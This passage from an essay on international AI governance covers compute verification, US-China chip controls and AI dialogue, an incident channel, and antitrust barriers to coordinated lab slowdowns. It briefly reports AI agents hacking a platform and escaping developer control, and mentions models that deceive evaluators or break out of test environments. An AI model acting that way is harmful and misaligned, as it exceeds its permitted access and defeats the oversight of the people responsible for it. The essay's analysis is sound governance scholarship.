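The conflict between openness and security that Coe and Vaynman describe also arises in data centres. War on the Rocks warns that an inspector who studies a data centre's chips, network and workloads to check a compute limit may also learn how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national security work and how a laboratory organises its most valuable process.

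Even limited reports can reveal a lot over time. If a company reports its totals regularly, a rival may be able to work out how often it runs experiments. Records of failed or idle chips may show how reliable a country's computers are. A rival can combine these reports with satellite images, job advertisements and published research, and AI makes this easier. The rival can also store the reports and analyse them again later with better AI. A company therefore has to consider what a future system might infer from data that looks harmless now.

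War on the Rocks proposes filterability as the answer. An agreement should separate the information that shows compliance from everything else, and the inspected side should be able to check what the monitors collected, what they kept and whom they told. A promise from the monitors to ignore the rest would not be enough. Under the reference agreement, for example, a sealed device might add up the operations and report to the secretariat only whether an undeclared run had crossed the limit. If it reported on fixed dates, even when nothing had happened, the timing would reveal nothing.

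Similar ideas have support in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, of Tsinghua University, argues for independent checks that do not expose model weights or trade secrets. The proposal is still only a principle. War on the Rocks says it is conjecture whether filtering would work against a determined state, which could tamper with the equipment or learn from the inspections in unforeseen ways.

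Filtering also creates a political problem, because a government that sees less has to accept more doubt about whether the other country is complying. Opponents of the agreement could cite that doubt to demand more access, which would expose more secrets and give opponents in the other country a reason to object. Better analysis would not necessarily settle the dispute, since it helps inspectors infer secrets as well as detect violations.

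Verification would become harder if the compute threshold for inspection fell. At 10^26 operations, inspectors could concentrate on a small number of large clusters, and governments might be able to keep their most sensitive work elsewhere. At 10^24, inspectors would need access to many smaller sites, including university clusters, businesses and military computers that have nothing to do with frontier AI. Governments that want to reveal as little as possible therefore have a reason to agree early, while dangerous training still requires data centres that are hard to hide.

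## How governments have acted on frontier AI

By December 2026 the United States and China had not agreed to limit or inspect AI training. They had restricted trade in chips, accused each other of bad faith and started to talk. Whether this record supports the argument from anarchy depends on what the argument predicts.

If states must compete because none can be sure of the others' restraint, a state in the lead would deny its rivals the means of catching up, and both sides would refuse inspections that would expose their laboratories. Their agreements would be little more than what game theorists call cheap talk, statements that a state can make without giving anything up and that bind nobody. For example, a government can install a hotline and still continue racing.

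If a government gave something up because it could check that its rival had done the same, that would be strong evidence against the argument. It might cancel a training run, admit a foreign inspector or announce large runs in advance. It would be weaker evidence if a government passed up an advantage it could easily have taken. Hostile conduct is harder to interpret. Jervis and Glaser think anarchy often favours cooperation, but they would also expect a government to race if it saw little danger in racing, so the reasons governments give for their conduct matter too.

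### Chips, copying and the American lead

The United States uses export controls to keep its best AI chips out of China. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the most advanced chip China could buy under licence was still Nvidia's second-tier H200, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

Chinese companies could also rent better chips in data centres abroad without importing any. On 16 November, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times. Four days later, Bessent said the government had curtailed remote access.

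Washington has no authority over China, but it can now, in effect, limit some frontier training outside its own territory because it controls something that Chinese laboratories need. A state can therefore restrain a rival's training without a world government. However, China has not consented to these restrictions, and Washington accepts no matching limit on American companies. The restrictions give the United States an advantage without assuring China about what American laboratories are doing.

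Export controls may also make later oversight harder. Bessent said that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. He has an interest in saying that the controls work, but Waltz would expect a state in China's position to make its own chips, since a rival that supplies them can also cut them off. American export records will not cover those chips, so if the two governments later agreed to count each other's chips, they would have to find more of them without those records.

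The H200 licences fit the argument from anarchy less well. Trump said in September that whoever wins AI wins, but a government that fully believed this would hardly sell its main rival any chip useful for training. Bessent had also voiced differences between his department and the Commerce Department over chip restrictions, though he later played them down. If anarchy allowed only one policy, senior officials would have less to disagree about. A realist can reply that selling second-best chips earns money and keeps Chinese companies dependent while preserving the American lead, so the licences are at most weak evidence against the argument.

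The two governments also disagree about the copying of American models. On 8 September three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to distil American models, which means training their own models on the American models' outputs. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that the accused firms include DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. China called the accusation groundless.

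If the accusation is true, it gives Washington a reason to distrust Chinese promises. It also weakens the case for racing, because a lead does not last if rivals can copy the leader's work. In Gan's model, the follower makes most of its early progress by learning from the leader, so when the leader speeds up, the follower does too.

### Why each side distrusts restraint

Trump's stated reason for refusing limits is that the United States is ahead. After the September summit in Washington, he told reporters that the country would not be "putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He put the American lead at a year or more and said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

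That reason has little to do with verification, because Trump would object to showing China what American laboratories do even if perfect inspectors could assure him that China was complying with an agreement. A large lead should also make restraint safer. In Gan's main example, a leader only six months ahead can pause for a year before its rival catches up, and Trump claims at least twice that lead. He uses his claimed lead as a reason to share nothing, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that the United States could slow down without falling behind.

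Trump also sees less danger in AI than advocates of oversight do. According to the American broadcaster VOA, he said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and he called the technology almost completely good, though with some bad elements that needed watching. In Roussel and colleagues' game, a state that thinks losing control would do little harm should race even if its rival pauses, so it has no use for an inspector. A government with Trump's beliefs might therefore refuse oversight even if verification were easy.

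The Pentagon's policy is more moderate in tone. Elbridge Colby, its top policy official, said at the start of December that the United States did not seek the "strangulation of China" and was open to bargaining. But he insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The balance cannot favour both Washington and Beijing, which is the conflict that Bull found in Hobbes.

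Beijing suspects that calls for restraint would preserve the American lead. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for slower frontier development and warning that a Chinese lead would endanger the world. Poe Zhao, an analyst of Chinese technology, told The Indian Express that the essay also called for blocking chip sales to China, restricting distillation and preventing the theft of model weights. On 14 September China's Foreign Ministry criticised threat narratives and vicious competition in response, but took no position on any specific way to slow development. Lim and Kok report that Beijing says it takes AI safety seriously but objects to measures that could restrict its ability to catch up.

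China's Commerce Ministry made a similar complaint on 1 December, when a spokesperson said Washington was using its rules on overseas computing power and advanced semiconductors to suppress Chinese AI (蕭, *商務部：美「商業風險提示」顛倒黑白 對中國法規污蔑抹黑*). Trump made the reverse accusation in September, telling reporters that China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was so far ahead.

Each government therefore treats the other's interest in restraint as an attempt to gain ground. This is Grieco's problem of relative gains. Both suspicions are reasonable about some proposals, since a freeze would favor the country in front and a slowdown by American companies alone would favor China. An agreement that only required each side to declare its largest training runs would be easier to defend because neither would have to stop training, though each would still learn how much computing the other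 used.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two leaders agreed to hold government talks on AI during Trump's visit to Beijing in May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in the United States in September as part of a round of trade consultations, China's Commerce Ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the session. Holding the dialogue within the trade talks gave it senior leaders and a regular schedule, but may also expose it to tariff disputes, much as the war in Ukraine disrupted inspections under New START.

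Later that month Xi made a state visit to Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but both governments afterwards announced in writing that they had set up an AI dialogue and would create a channel for reporting AI incidents. Both commitments appear in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which calls AI "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers, and in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

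| Subject | Form of the commitment by early December | What the public does not know |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Written statements by both governments | Its agenda and any results |
| Channel for AI incidents | Written statements by both governments | What counts as an incident and who would answer |
| Military crisis communications | Chinese statement that both sides would sign a memorandum | The text, which officials had not finished |
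| Exchange of methods for testing models before release | Bessent's statement that he expected one | Whether it has happened |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's account of what the leaders agreed | The exact terms and how anyone would monitor them |

None of these commitments is a treaty, and none provides for inspectors or penalties. The American chip rules bind companies under American law, but China never agreed to them.

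The incident channel could still be useful. In July a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. If such agents got into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an American attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche as saying it is unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A direct line would at least let American officials explain quickly what had happened. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that such a channel doesn't require trust, because it is based on dangers both countries face.

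A call between the two governments might go unanswered. When American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, by accident according to Washington, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, also told Lim and Kok that the plan leaves out private companies and would do little to reduce competition. A laboratory is likely to know about an escaped agent before its government does, so how quickly one government can warn the other depends on how quickly the company reports the escape.

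The channel deals with accidents after they happen and does not cover training. It could become a first step towards monitoring if the two governments used it to announce large training runs, which would require many of the same contacts and definitions as reporting accidents. Neither has publicly proposed this, and Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", a position he also attributed to China. According to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*, however, Xi wanted the two countries to ensure that AI always develops under human control.

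The understanding reached in Shenzhen on 19 November is harder to assess. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. VOA reports that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting mentions preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control, but not limits on military systems.

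Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in any military decision that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first might require an officer to approve every strike. Under the second, an officer could approve an operation in the morning and let software choose the targets for the rest of the day. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

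The understanding has a precedent in November 2024, when Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. That promise was relatively easy to make because neither country gains much by handing nuclear decisions to a machine. In ordinary combat, though, faster decisions can bring an advantage. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military has tried to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions belong to people. An outside observer could rarely tell whether an officer had made a decision or only approved a machine's recommendation. The understanding may reflect a sincere shared interest, but it would do little to reassure a government that doubted the other's word.

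It is unclear whether the two governments have held another session of the AI dialogue. The White House said in September that the next exchange would take place by November, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took this to mean at the Shenzhen summit. But five days after that summit, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session as due in November, and 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as 27 November. No public report of that session seems to have appeared by 5 December, though officials may have met without announcing it. Trump expects to see Xi again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Аргументы и факты's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

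### Testing finished models

The dialogue may next turn to testing models before release. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods, but he warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). In Caixin, Gilad Abiri argues that the two governments should now discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

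MacCarthy had proposed a fuller version in July. A neutral technical body would set standards for the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. Authorised auditors would test American and Chinese models against these standards and certify those that passed. The United States could enforce the standards on openly available Chinese models by requiring the websites that distribute such models to host only certified ones. China could adopt a similar system or accept American certificates.

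MacCarthy argues that the United States and China would both benefit from security guarantees for AI models. Without them, each government is likely to ban the other's models, which would harm users in both countries. Many American companies use Chinese models, and Chinese researchers use American ones through intermediaries abroad. Both governments already have some of the controls that a system of guarantees would need. The United States has export controls on models. China reviews AI systems before their public release, mainly to control content, and is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed.

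Governments find it easier to negotiate over the release of AI models than over their training, because each can test its own companies' models and share only its methods. But testing released models does not solve the hardest problem of oversight, because it cannot reveal a secret training run. A government that fears a rival's military AI would learn little from the products that rival chooses to sell. Testing before release also comes too late if a system escapes its developer's control during training. The proposal is best understood as a way for two governments to practise working together on a less sensitive subject.

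### Other governments and the United Nations

The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on governing it. Chatham House finds that neither the UN nor any other international forum, such as the OECD or the G20, has yet made substantial progress. It also warns that because the UN decides by consensus, its members tend to agree only on the least demanding terms. Because Trump opposes global regulation, any framework that every member accepted would probably leave training runs unregulated.

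Smaller powers have not filled the gap. Chatham House finds that many developing countries depend on American or Chinese technology and care more about getting access to AI than about regulating it. The European Union has shifted its focus to competitiveness, partly because it fears an American reaction. These powers have reasons to want oversight of risks they cannot control, but pressing for it could annoy the countries that supply their chips and models.

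China has gone further in its domestic policy documents than in its international ones. A national standards committee released the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, which covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments. It recommends that developers check safety during training. Zhao stresses that the framework is guidance and gives independent evaluators no enforceable right to continuing access to training.

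The framework is still evidence about the Chinese government's beliefs, since an official body has now described in detail the loss of control that Wagman believes neither government wants. But a government gives up little by issuing guidance, and Beijing has not offered to let anyone check whether its developers follow it.

### How much the record proves

No government has given a foreign inspector access to a frontier training run. Chatham House blames structural barriers in both countries. Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* reaches a similar conclusion about agreements made before a crisis. Governments disagree about how much AI matters, and their views change faster than diplomats can negotiate. The EU's AI Act began as technical legislation on a marginal subject and almost failed once AI became politically important. A treaty between rivals would face the same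 danger with much more at stake.

This explanation is strongest for chips. The Biden administration also restricted them, and Leicht describes its plan to sort countries into three tiers and give only the first unlimited access to American chips. The Trump administration changed many of its predecessor's AI policies but has tightened controls on remote access. Since two such different administrations have both tried to deny China computing power, the rivalry probably explains more than either president's opinions.

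The refusal of inspection is weaker evidence, because neither government seems to have proposed inspection to the other. In the 1963 test-ban talks, Moscow and Washington each proposed a number of inspection visits but could not agree on the figure. Nothing comparable has happened over AI. Neither government appears to want inspectors enough to ask for them, but there is no evidence that they tried to agree on terms and failed.

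The absence of inspection so far is only weak evidence that rivals can never accept inspection of AI training. Suppose someone thinks this view is as likely as the alternative, that rivals can accept inspection but have only begun to negotiate. On the first view, there was no chance of inspection by December 2026. On the second, there was perhaps a 5% chance, since the dialogue first met in September. The absence of inspection should then raise confidence in the first view only from 50% to 51%. Counting from 2023, when both countries signed the Bletchley declaration on AI safety, the chance of inspection by now on the second view might have been 20%, which would raise confidence in the first view to 56%. These percentages are rough guesses, but ten more years without inspection would be much stronger evidence than the first few months of talks.

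The American government's stated reasons partly support MacCarthy's view that the rivalry is a matter of policy. Trump cites the country's lead and the benefits of AI, and a later president might judge both differently. Even then, China would have to accept some form of access, and if its laboratories had caught up by that time, each side would have less time to react to cheating. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the Straits Times, thinks that Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks with China. If Chan is right, Trump is more willing to talk because of the same lead that makes him unwilling to accept limits.

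Chatham House and Leicht both expect a crisis to move governments more than argument will. Leicht's examples are the Washington naval treaty, which became possible when Britain could no longer afford the naval arms race, and the 2015 agreement with Iran, which dealt with one danger from one country. Leicht therefore recommends preparing narrow proposals that leaders could adopt at short notice. The hacking by OpenAI's agents in 2026 was a mild test of this theory. It made calls for common standards more urgent, but the two governments have so far agreed only on a channel for discussing such incidents.

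A larger crisis might persuade governments to accept inspection, but it might also be the disaster that inspection was supposed to prevent. Even if they had time to respond, they could not create a register of chips or a trusted meter during an emergency summit, so they would have to rely on existing records and equipment to verify a pause.

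## Whether companies are in the same position as states

OpenAI and Anthropic answer to the same Congress and courts. If each fears the other will cut corners, either can ask for a law that binds both, and the government can enforce it with fines or by closing a data centre. The argument from anarchy therefore does not excuse a race between them.

Companies can reply that Congress has passed no such law. That is a fair answer from a company asked to stop alone, since it might only lose its customers to a less careful rival. But the race then continues because a government chose not to intervene, and a company that lobbies against licensing cannot also excuse itself by saying that nobody can restrain its competitors.

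An American company and a Chinese one have no common authority, but each has a state that could bind it. Suppose OpenAI and DeepSeek would each limit their training if the other did. They would not have to rely on each other's word, because the US government could enforce the limit on OpenAI through licensing, and the Chinese government could do the same with DeepSeek. Only the two governments would then need a self-enforcing agreement. Ten companies that had to reassure one another directly would form 45 pairs, while two governments form one. This helps only if each government is able and willing to control its own companies.

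### Hobbes on companies inside a state

In chapter 22 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that only a commonwealth is independent, and that every other body of people joined in one business is subordinate to the sovereign of the country it is in. A chartered company gets its powers from its charter, and ordinary law sets the limits on anything the charter doesn't cover. If the company's assembly commits a crime, the sovereign can fine the company or dissolve it, which Hobbes calls capital punishment for an artificial body. He holds responsible only the members who voted for the crime, so he advises dissenters to have their objections recorded.

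When a member complains that a company has injured him, the sovereign's judges decide, because the company is only a fellow subject and may not judge its own case. The same reasoning counts against letting a laboratory decide whether its own training run is safe enough for everyone else.

Hobbes adds that a foreign power's authority has no public standing in another sovereign's territory. An inspectorate set up by a treaty between the United States and China could therefore enter a laboratory in California only if American law allowed it.

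In chapter 29 of the same book, *Of Those Things that Weaken, or Tend to the Dissolution of a Commonwealth*, Hobbes is less confident that companies will stay subordinate to the state. He counts a great number of corporations among a state's infirmities and describes them as small commonwealths inside a larger one, "like wormes in the entrayles" of a man. He lists them alongside a town large enough to raise and pay for its own army. In both cases, the danger seems to be that a part of the state could do without the rest. He treats monopolies as a separate disease, in which the country's money collects in a few private hands as blood collects in an inflamed chest.

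Hobbes also warns in this chapter that a king who gives up a necessary power to gain the throne will look unjust when he takes it back, even if public safety requires it, and that foreign states will gladly support subjects who resist him. A government that has let companies train whatever they like for years could meet the same resistance when it introduces licences, and another country might invite the companies to move there. Hobbes was arguing for absolute government, but his warning is a reason to legislate early even for those who reject that conclusion.

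### A subject, an instrument or a power

Chesterman (2026), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, suggests that the most important divide in AI may be between public and private, rather than between East and West or North and South. Industry released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI Index tracked in 2022. Singh and Reuel (2025), in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, object to treating the relationship between states and companies as a simple contest, since each can strengthen as well as weaken the other. This literature describes frontier companies in three ways, which lead to different kinds of oversight.

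In the most traditional view, a company is a subject of its state. China has treated its technology companies this way. Between 2020 and 2023 it broke up several of them and divided Alibaba into six, which according to Chesterman wiped trillions of dollars off the companies' share value. American authorities have been gentler. In September 2026 a federal judge who had found that Google illegally monopolised parts of the advertising market declined to break up the business, but ordered six years of oversight by a compliance monitor and a technical committee, as Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports. The order puts outside monitors into a company that trains frontier models, although it concerns advertising and Google plans to appeal the underlying ruling.

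If companies are subjects of a state, its government can license and inspect them all, giving each company the assurance about its rivals that it otherwise lacks. Singh and Reuel list other means of control, including the power grid, the supply of chips and compulsory safety tests by outsiders. Internationally, each government would answer for its own companies.

Another view is that the company is an instrument of its state. In *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays on the owners of technology companies, Jack Taggart and Seth Schindler argue that rivalry with China has forced American companies to serve national strategy. Sam Altman launched OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project at the White House, and part of its purpose was to supply American allies with AI and chips. Apple tried to stay neutral by moving some production to India and Vietnam,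 but the Trump administration reprimanded it for not moving the work to the United States.

A laboratory of this kind is in much the same position as the government behind it, so the premises hold for it as far as they hold for states. A domestic licence meant to slow it down would defeat the government's purpose, so oversight would have to begin with an agreement between governments. The government's power to direct its companies to race would help such an agreement, because it could use the same power to make them stop.

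Nationalisation would make this description legally true. Chesterman thinks that states could take over AI companies if the systems became so essential to security or the economy that oversight was not enough, although no government seems to want that fight now. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted a similar step, a government AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Supporters can argue that a single owner would end the race between domestic companies, guard the models better and give the decisions to officials whom voters can remove. The main objection is that whoever controlled the executive would also control the most capable AI, and there would be no competing laboratory to turn to.

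Nationalising a laboratory would make the American promise easier to keep, because Washington would no longer have to make promises on behalf of private firms. It would also make the promise harder to check, because Beijing's inspectors would be asking to enter a site full of state secrets, and Coe and Vaynman found that inspection most often fails at such sites. Beijing would also regard a government laboratory as a weapons programme.

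In the third description, the company is a power that its state cannot command. Alina Utrata, in the collection by Atal and colleagues, writes that in 2022 Elon Musk disabled access to Starlink, the satellite network of his company SpaceX, to thwart a Ukrainian counteroffensive. Ukraine depended on a system that Musk could switch off, so he did not have to persuade any official. Sarah Logan adds that large platforms can win concessions by threatening to leave a country, as American companies did over Australia's media law. Singh and Reuel fear that AI companies could do the same by threatening to relocate.

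The evidence does not show that such a company is beyond the command of governments. If it were, it would be in the position of a state, and governments would have to negotiate with it as a party to any agreement. After the Starlink incident, a Pentagon official complained, "It wasn't like we could hold him in breach of contract". That suggests the government had failed to secure a right to the service, not that it had a right it couldn't enforce. Singh and Reuel also note that some companies' market values exceed the annual output of small countries, but this compares what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits with what a country produces in one year.

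Threats to relocate should also be less effective for frontier training than for a website. Engineers can move abroad and a model fits on a few disks, but 100,000 chips need a new building and power supply, and the United States can block their export. A small country that hosts a company's office, such as Singapore or Ireland, has much less bargaining power, so the threat may deter it from regulating even if it does little to deter the United States.

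American laboratories in late 2026 look mostly like subjects that the government has chosen to regulate lightly, and partly like its instruments. This could change, since officials who rely on a company's models may hesitate to suspend its licence. Logan reports that three American companies already hold 63% of the world market for cloud computing, and that Britain and Japan run government services on their platforms.

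### The East India Company

Chesterman and other writers compare today's technology companies with the East India Company, which began as a group of London merchants in 1600 and came to rule much of India. It is the best historical case of a company that behaved like a state. It collected taxes, made treaties and had its own army.

A government with authority over a company at home may be unable to make it keep an agreement abroad. In 1619 the English and Dutch governments made their two East India companies share the spice trade instead of fighting over it. The companies' men in Asia resented the agreement, and in 1623 Dutch officials on the island of Amboyna executed ten Englishmen for an alleged plot. Nobody in the Moluccas could make either company keep the agreement, and news of the executions took more than a year to reach London. The partnership collapsed, although neither government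 had wanted it to.

The most important differences between AI companies and these trading companies are that AI companies have no armies and that police can reach their largest data centres within an hour. A government that learns of an unlicensed training run can cut the power the same day. The two kinds of company are more alike in how governments depend on them for information. The British government depended on the East India Company for its information about India, and a government with few engineers of its own depends on an AI company to explain what happened in a training run. Inspectors with independent access to the records would reduce that dependence.

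The end of the East India Company's rule gives some support to the view that states can recover control from companies. After the Indian Rebellion of 1857, Parliament transferred the Company's territories, armies and administration to the Crown and replaced its directors with a minister. But Parliament had been trying to supervise the Company since 1773, and ended its rule only after the rebellion 84 years later. If AI can cause irreversible harm, taking control after a disaster would be of little use.

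When the British Crown took over the government of India from the East India Company in 1858, it changed who in Britain was in charge but did not make British rule answerable to Indians. Nationalising an AI laboratory would likewise change who controls it without giving people in other countries any say in the risks it takes.

### Rivalry for profit and rivalry for survival

Waltz's comparison of states to firms in a market obscures how much more people can lose when a state is defeated than when a company fails. When a company fails, its engineers find other jobs, its creditors divide what is left, and its founders may start again. Citizens may also survive the defeat of their state, as Jaede pointed out, but their survival is not guaranteed.

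Because companies mostly compete for money, money can compensate them for holding back. Suppose a laboratory would lose $10 billion by pausing for six months while its rivals continued, but only $2 billion if they all paused, since it would keep its customers. A law requiring them all to pause would cut its loss by four-fifths, and a government could cover the remaining $2 billion with tax relief or public contracts. States sometimes pay one another for restraint too, but no payment would compensate a state for being conquered, and a rival that received a payment might spend it on arms.

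Investors can also own shares in competing companies. Google has bought part of Anthropic, so it gains something if its competitor wins, whereas the United States has no comparable stake in China's success. A company can leave the contest by merging with a rival or by selling products built on another company's model. States cannot leave the system they are in, and few would agree to merge.

Courts can make a company pay for the harm it does, which in theory gives it a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. But liability works badly for catastrophes, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Imagine a company worth $500 billion that could earn an extra $20 billion by skipping safety work, at a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, five times the gain. But the company's expected loss is only 1% of $500 billion, or $5 billion, so skipping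 the work is still profitable. For risks of this size, a government has to require precautions before the training run, which it can do through licensing.

The number of players makes cooperation harder for companies than for states. Axelrod and Keohane expected cooperation to be more difficult with more parties, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues each additional team lowers everyone's safety. New laboratories can also enter the race whenever investors will pay for the chips, while new great powers rarely appear. If four companies agreed to slow down, a fifth could take their customers, but a government licensing requirement would apply to the fifth company too.

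Not everyone who runs a laboratory is after profit. Atal notes that many technology companies have two classes of shares, which let founders keep control and pursue political aims at the shareholders' expense. Altman told the *New Yorker* that Musk wanted the world saved, but only if Musk could be the one to save it. That motive is closer to what Hobbes called glory than to competition for gain, and compensation would not satisfy it. Some founders also believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will be impossible to catch, so they will treat a rival's lead as a threat to survival even though it is legally a loss of business.

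These differences make a race between companies easier to stop than a race between states if someone with authority over the companies tries to stop it, but they do not make it easy for the companies to stop on their own.

### When the law forbids rivals to agree

According to the argument from anarchy, rivals fail to agree on restraint because nobody can enforce their agreement. For American companies, such an agreement might also be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to produce less is a standard example.

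In chapter 22 of Leviathan, Hobbes writes that merchants form corporations to increase their profits by becoming the only buyers and the only sellers. At home, he says, they pay producers too little for exports and charge customers too much for imports. He allows leagues between sovereigns but mostly not between subjects, because no power stands over sovereigns to protect their rights, whereas subjects can turn to their own sovereign. He therefore considers leagues of subjects unnecessary, and unlawful if their purpose is evil or unknown.

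This reasoning assumes that the government either limits dangerous training itself or lets companies limit it by agreement. If it does neither, two laboratories in California are in one respect worse placed than the United States and China, which may at least lawfully negotiate. Each laboratory needs some confidence that the other will hold back, and antitrust law discourages the conversations that might produce it. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of prosecution may deter even plainly beneficial joint safety testing.

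In an essay of 12 September 2026, Amodei called for a joint slowdown, which Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly endorsed the same day. The issue reached court on 18 September, when four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying customers. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the subscribers allege that the companies agreed to make slower progress than competition would produce, which would reduce the value of the subscriptions.

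The plaintiffs accept that AI may be dangerous and do not object to a company slowing down on its own. They object to replacing individual accountability with collective restraint, which they call a "shortcut." Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) explains that they also do not object to the companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their theory therefore leaves the government free to impose the slowdown that they say companies may not arrange. They also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several laboratories described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Because the signatories were asking the government to support a global effort, the statement is better evidence that the laboratories face a problem of assurance than that they conspired.

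No ruling had been reported by 8 November, when Legal 500 summarised the case. The subscribers have to show that the executives' public statements amounted to an agreement. They may also struggle to show that it harmed them. In another recent case, a federal judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. Subscribers to Claude or ChatGPT would similarly have to identify what a faster race would have given them.

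Amodei had foreseen the difficulty and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". According to Huamani's report in the Los Angeles Times, Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The companies' later request seems to have been wider. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

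Officials were suspicious. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from newcomers. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* also reports a milder response from Stanley Woodward at the Justice Department, who offered to meet any laboratory with a specific concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. That statement reassured companies they could share technical information about attacks. Laboratories could probably tell one another about a dangerous flaw in a model on the same basis. An agreement on when to release models, how much to spend on training or how fast to advance is much closer to what antitrust law forbids.

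In *AI Pacing Agreements*, the law firm Holland & Knight similarly argues that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output, and that existing statutes for research ventures give only partial protection. Mondaq notes that official guidance would not settle the matter either, because it binds only the agencies' own decisions to prosecute, and private plaintiffs could still sue.

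*AI & Antitrust* (2026), published by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November, presents a panel of antitrust experts' answers on whether a safety slowdown needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help, such as letters stating whether the Justice Department would challenge a particular plan. One recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought major developers had already shown that they lacked the incentive to protect the public, and preferred regulation in advance. The Chamber represents businesses, chose the experts, and did not publish how many held each view, so the answers are a better guide to the arguments than to professional opinion.

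One expert cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. Laboratories that agreed to slow down on the grounds that competition makes AI unsafe would be using nearly the same defence.

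The refusal makes sense if one asks who should decide how much risk the public bears. If four companies agreed on the pace of AI development, they might choose one that suited their profits, and the public could not vote them out. If a legislature sets the limit, companies that keep to it are obeying a law, and their rivals have to obey it too. Antitrust law therefore strengthens the case for public licensing, and it obstructs safety mainly when the government fails to regulate. In the meantime, an antitrust waiver limited to sharing test results and accident reports would create little risk of a cartel.

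The same reasoning applies to companies in different countries. An American and a Chinese laboratory that agreed privately to cap their training could face an antitrust suit in the United States. If their governments had ordered the cap, the suit would be much weaker. In 2021 an American appeals court dismissed a price-fixing case against Chinese makers of vitamin C because Chinese law had required them to coordinate their prices.

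### Inspecting private chemical plants

Only states can join the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, but it already applies to private companies through them. Each member must make violations by anyone on its territory a crime and create a national authority that collects declarations from chemical plants. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit private factories to check the declarations. At plants that handle some of the more dangerous industrial chemicals, they give at least 48 hours' notice and normally stay no longer than four days. National officials escort them, and the company can keep them away from processes unrelated to the convention.

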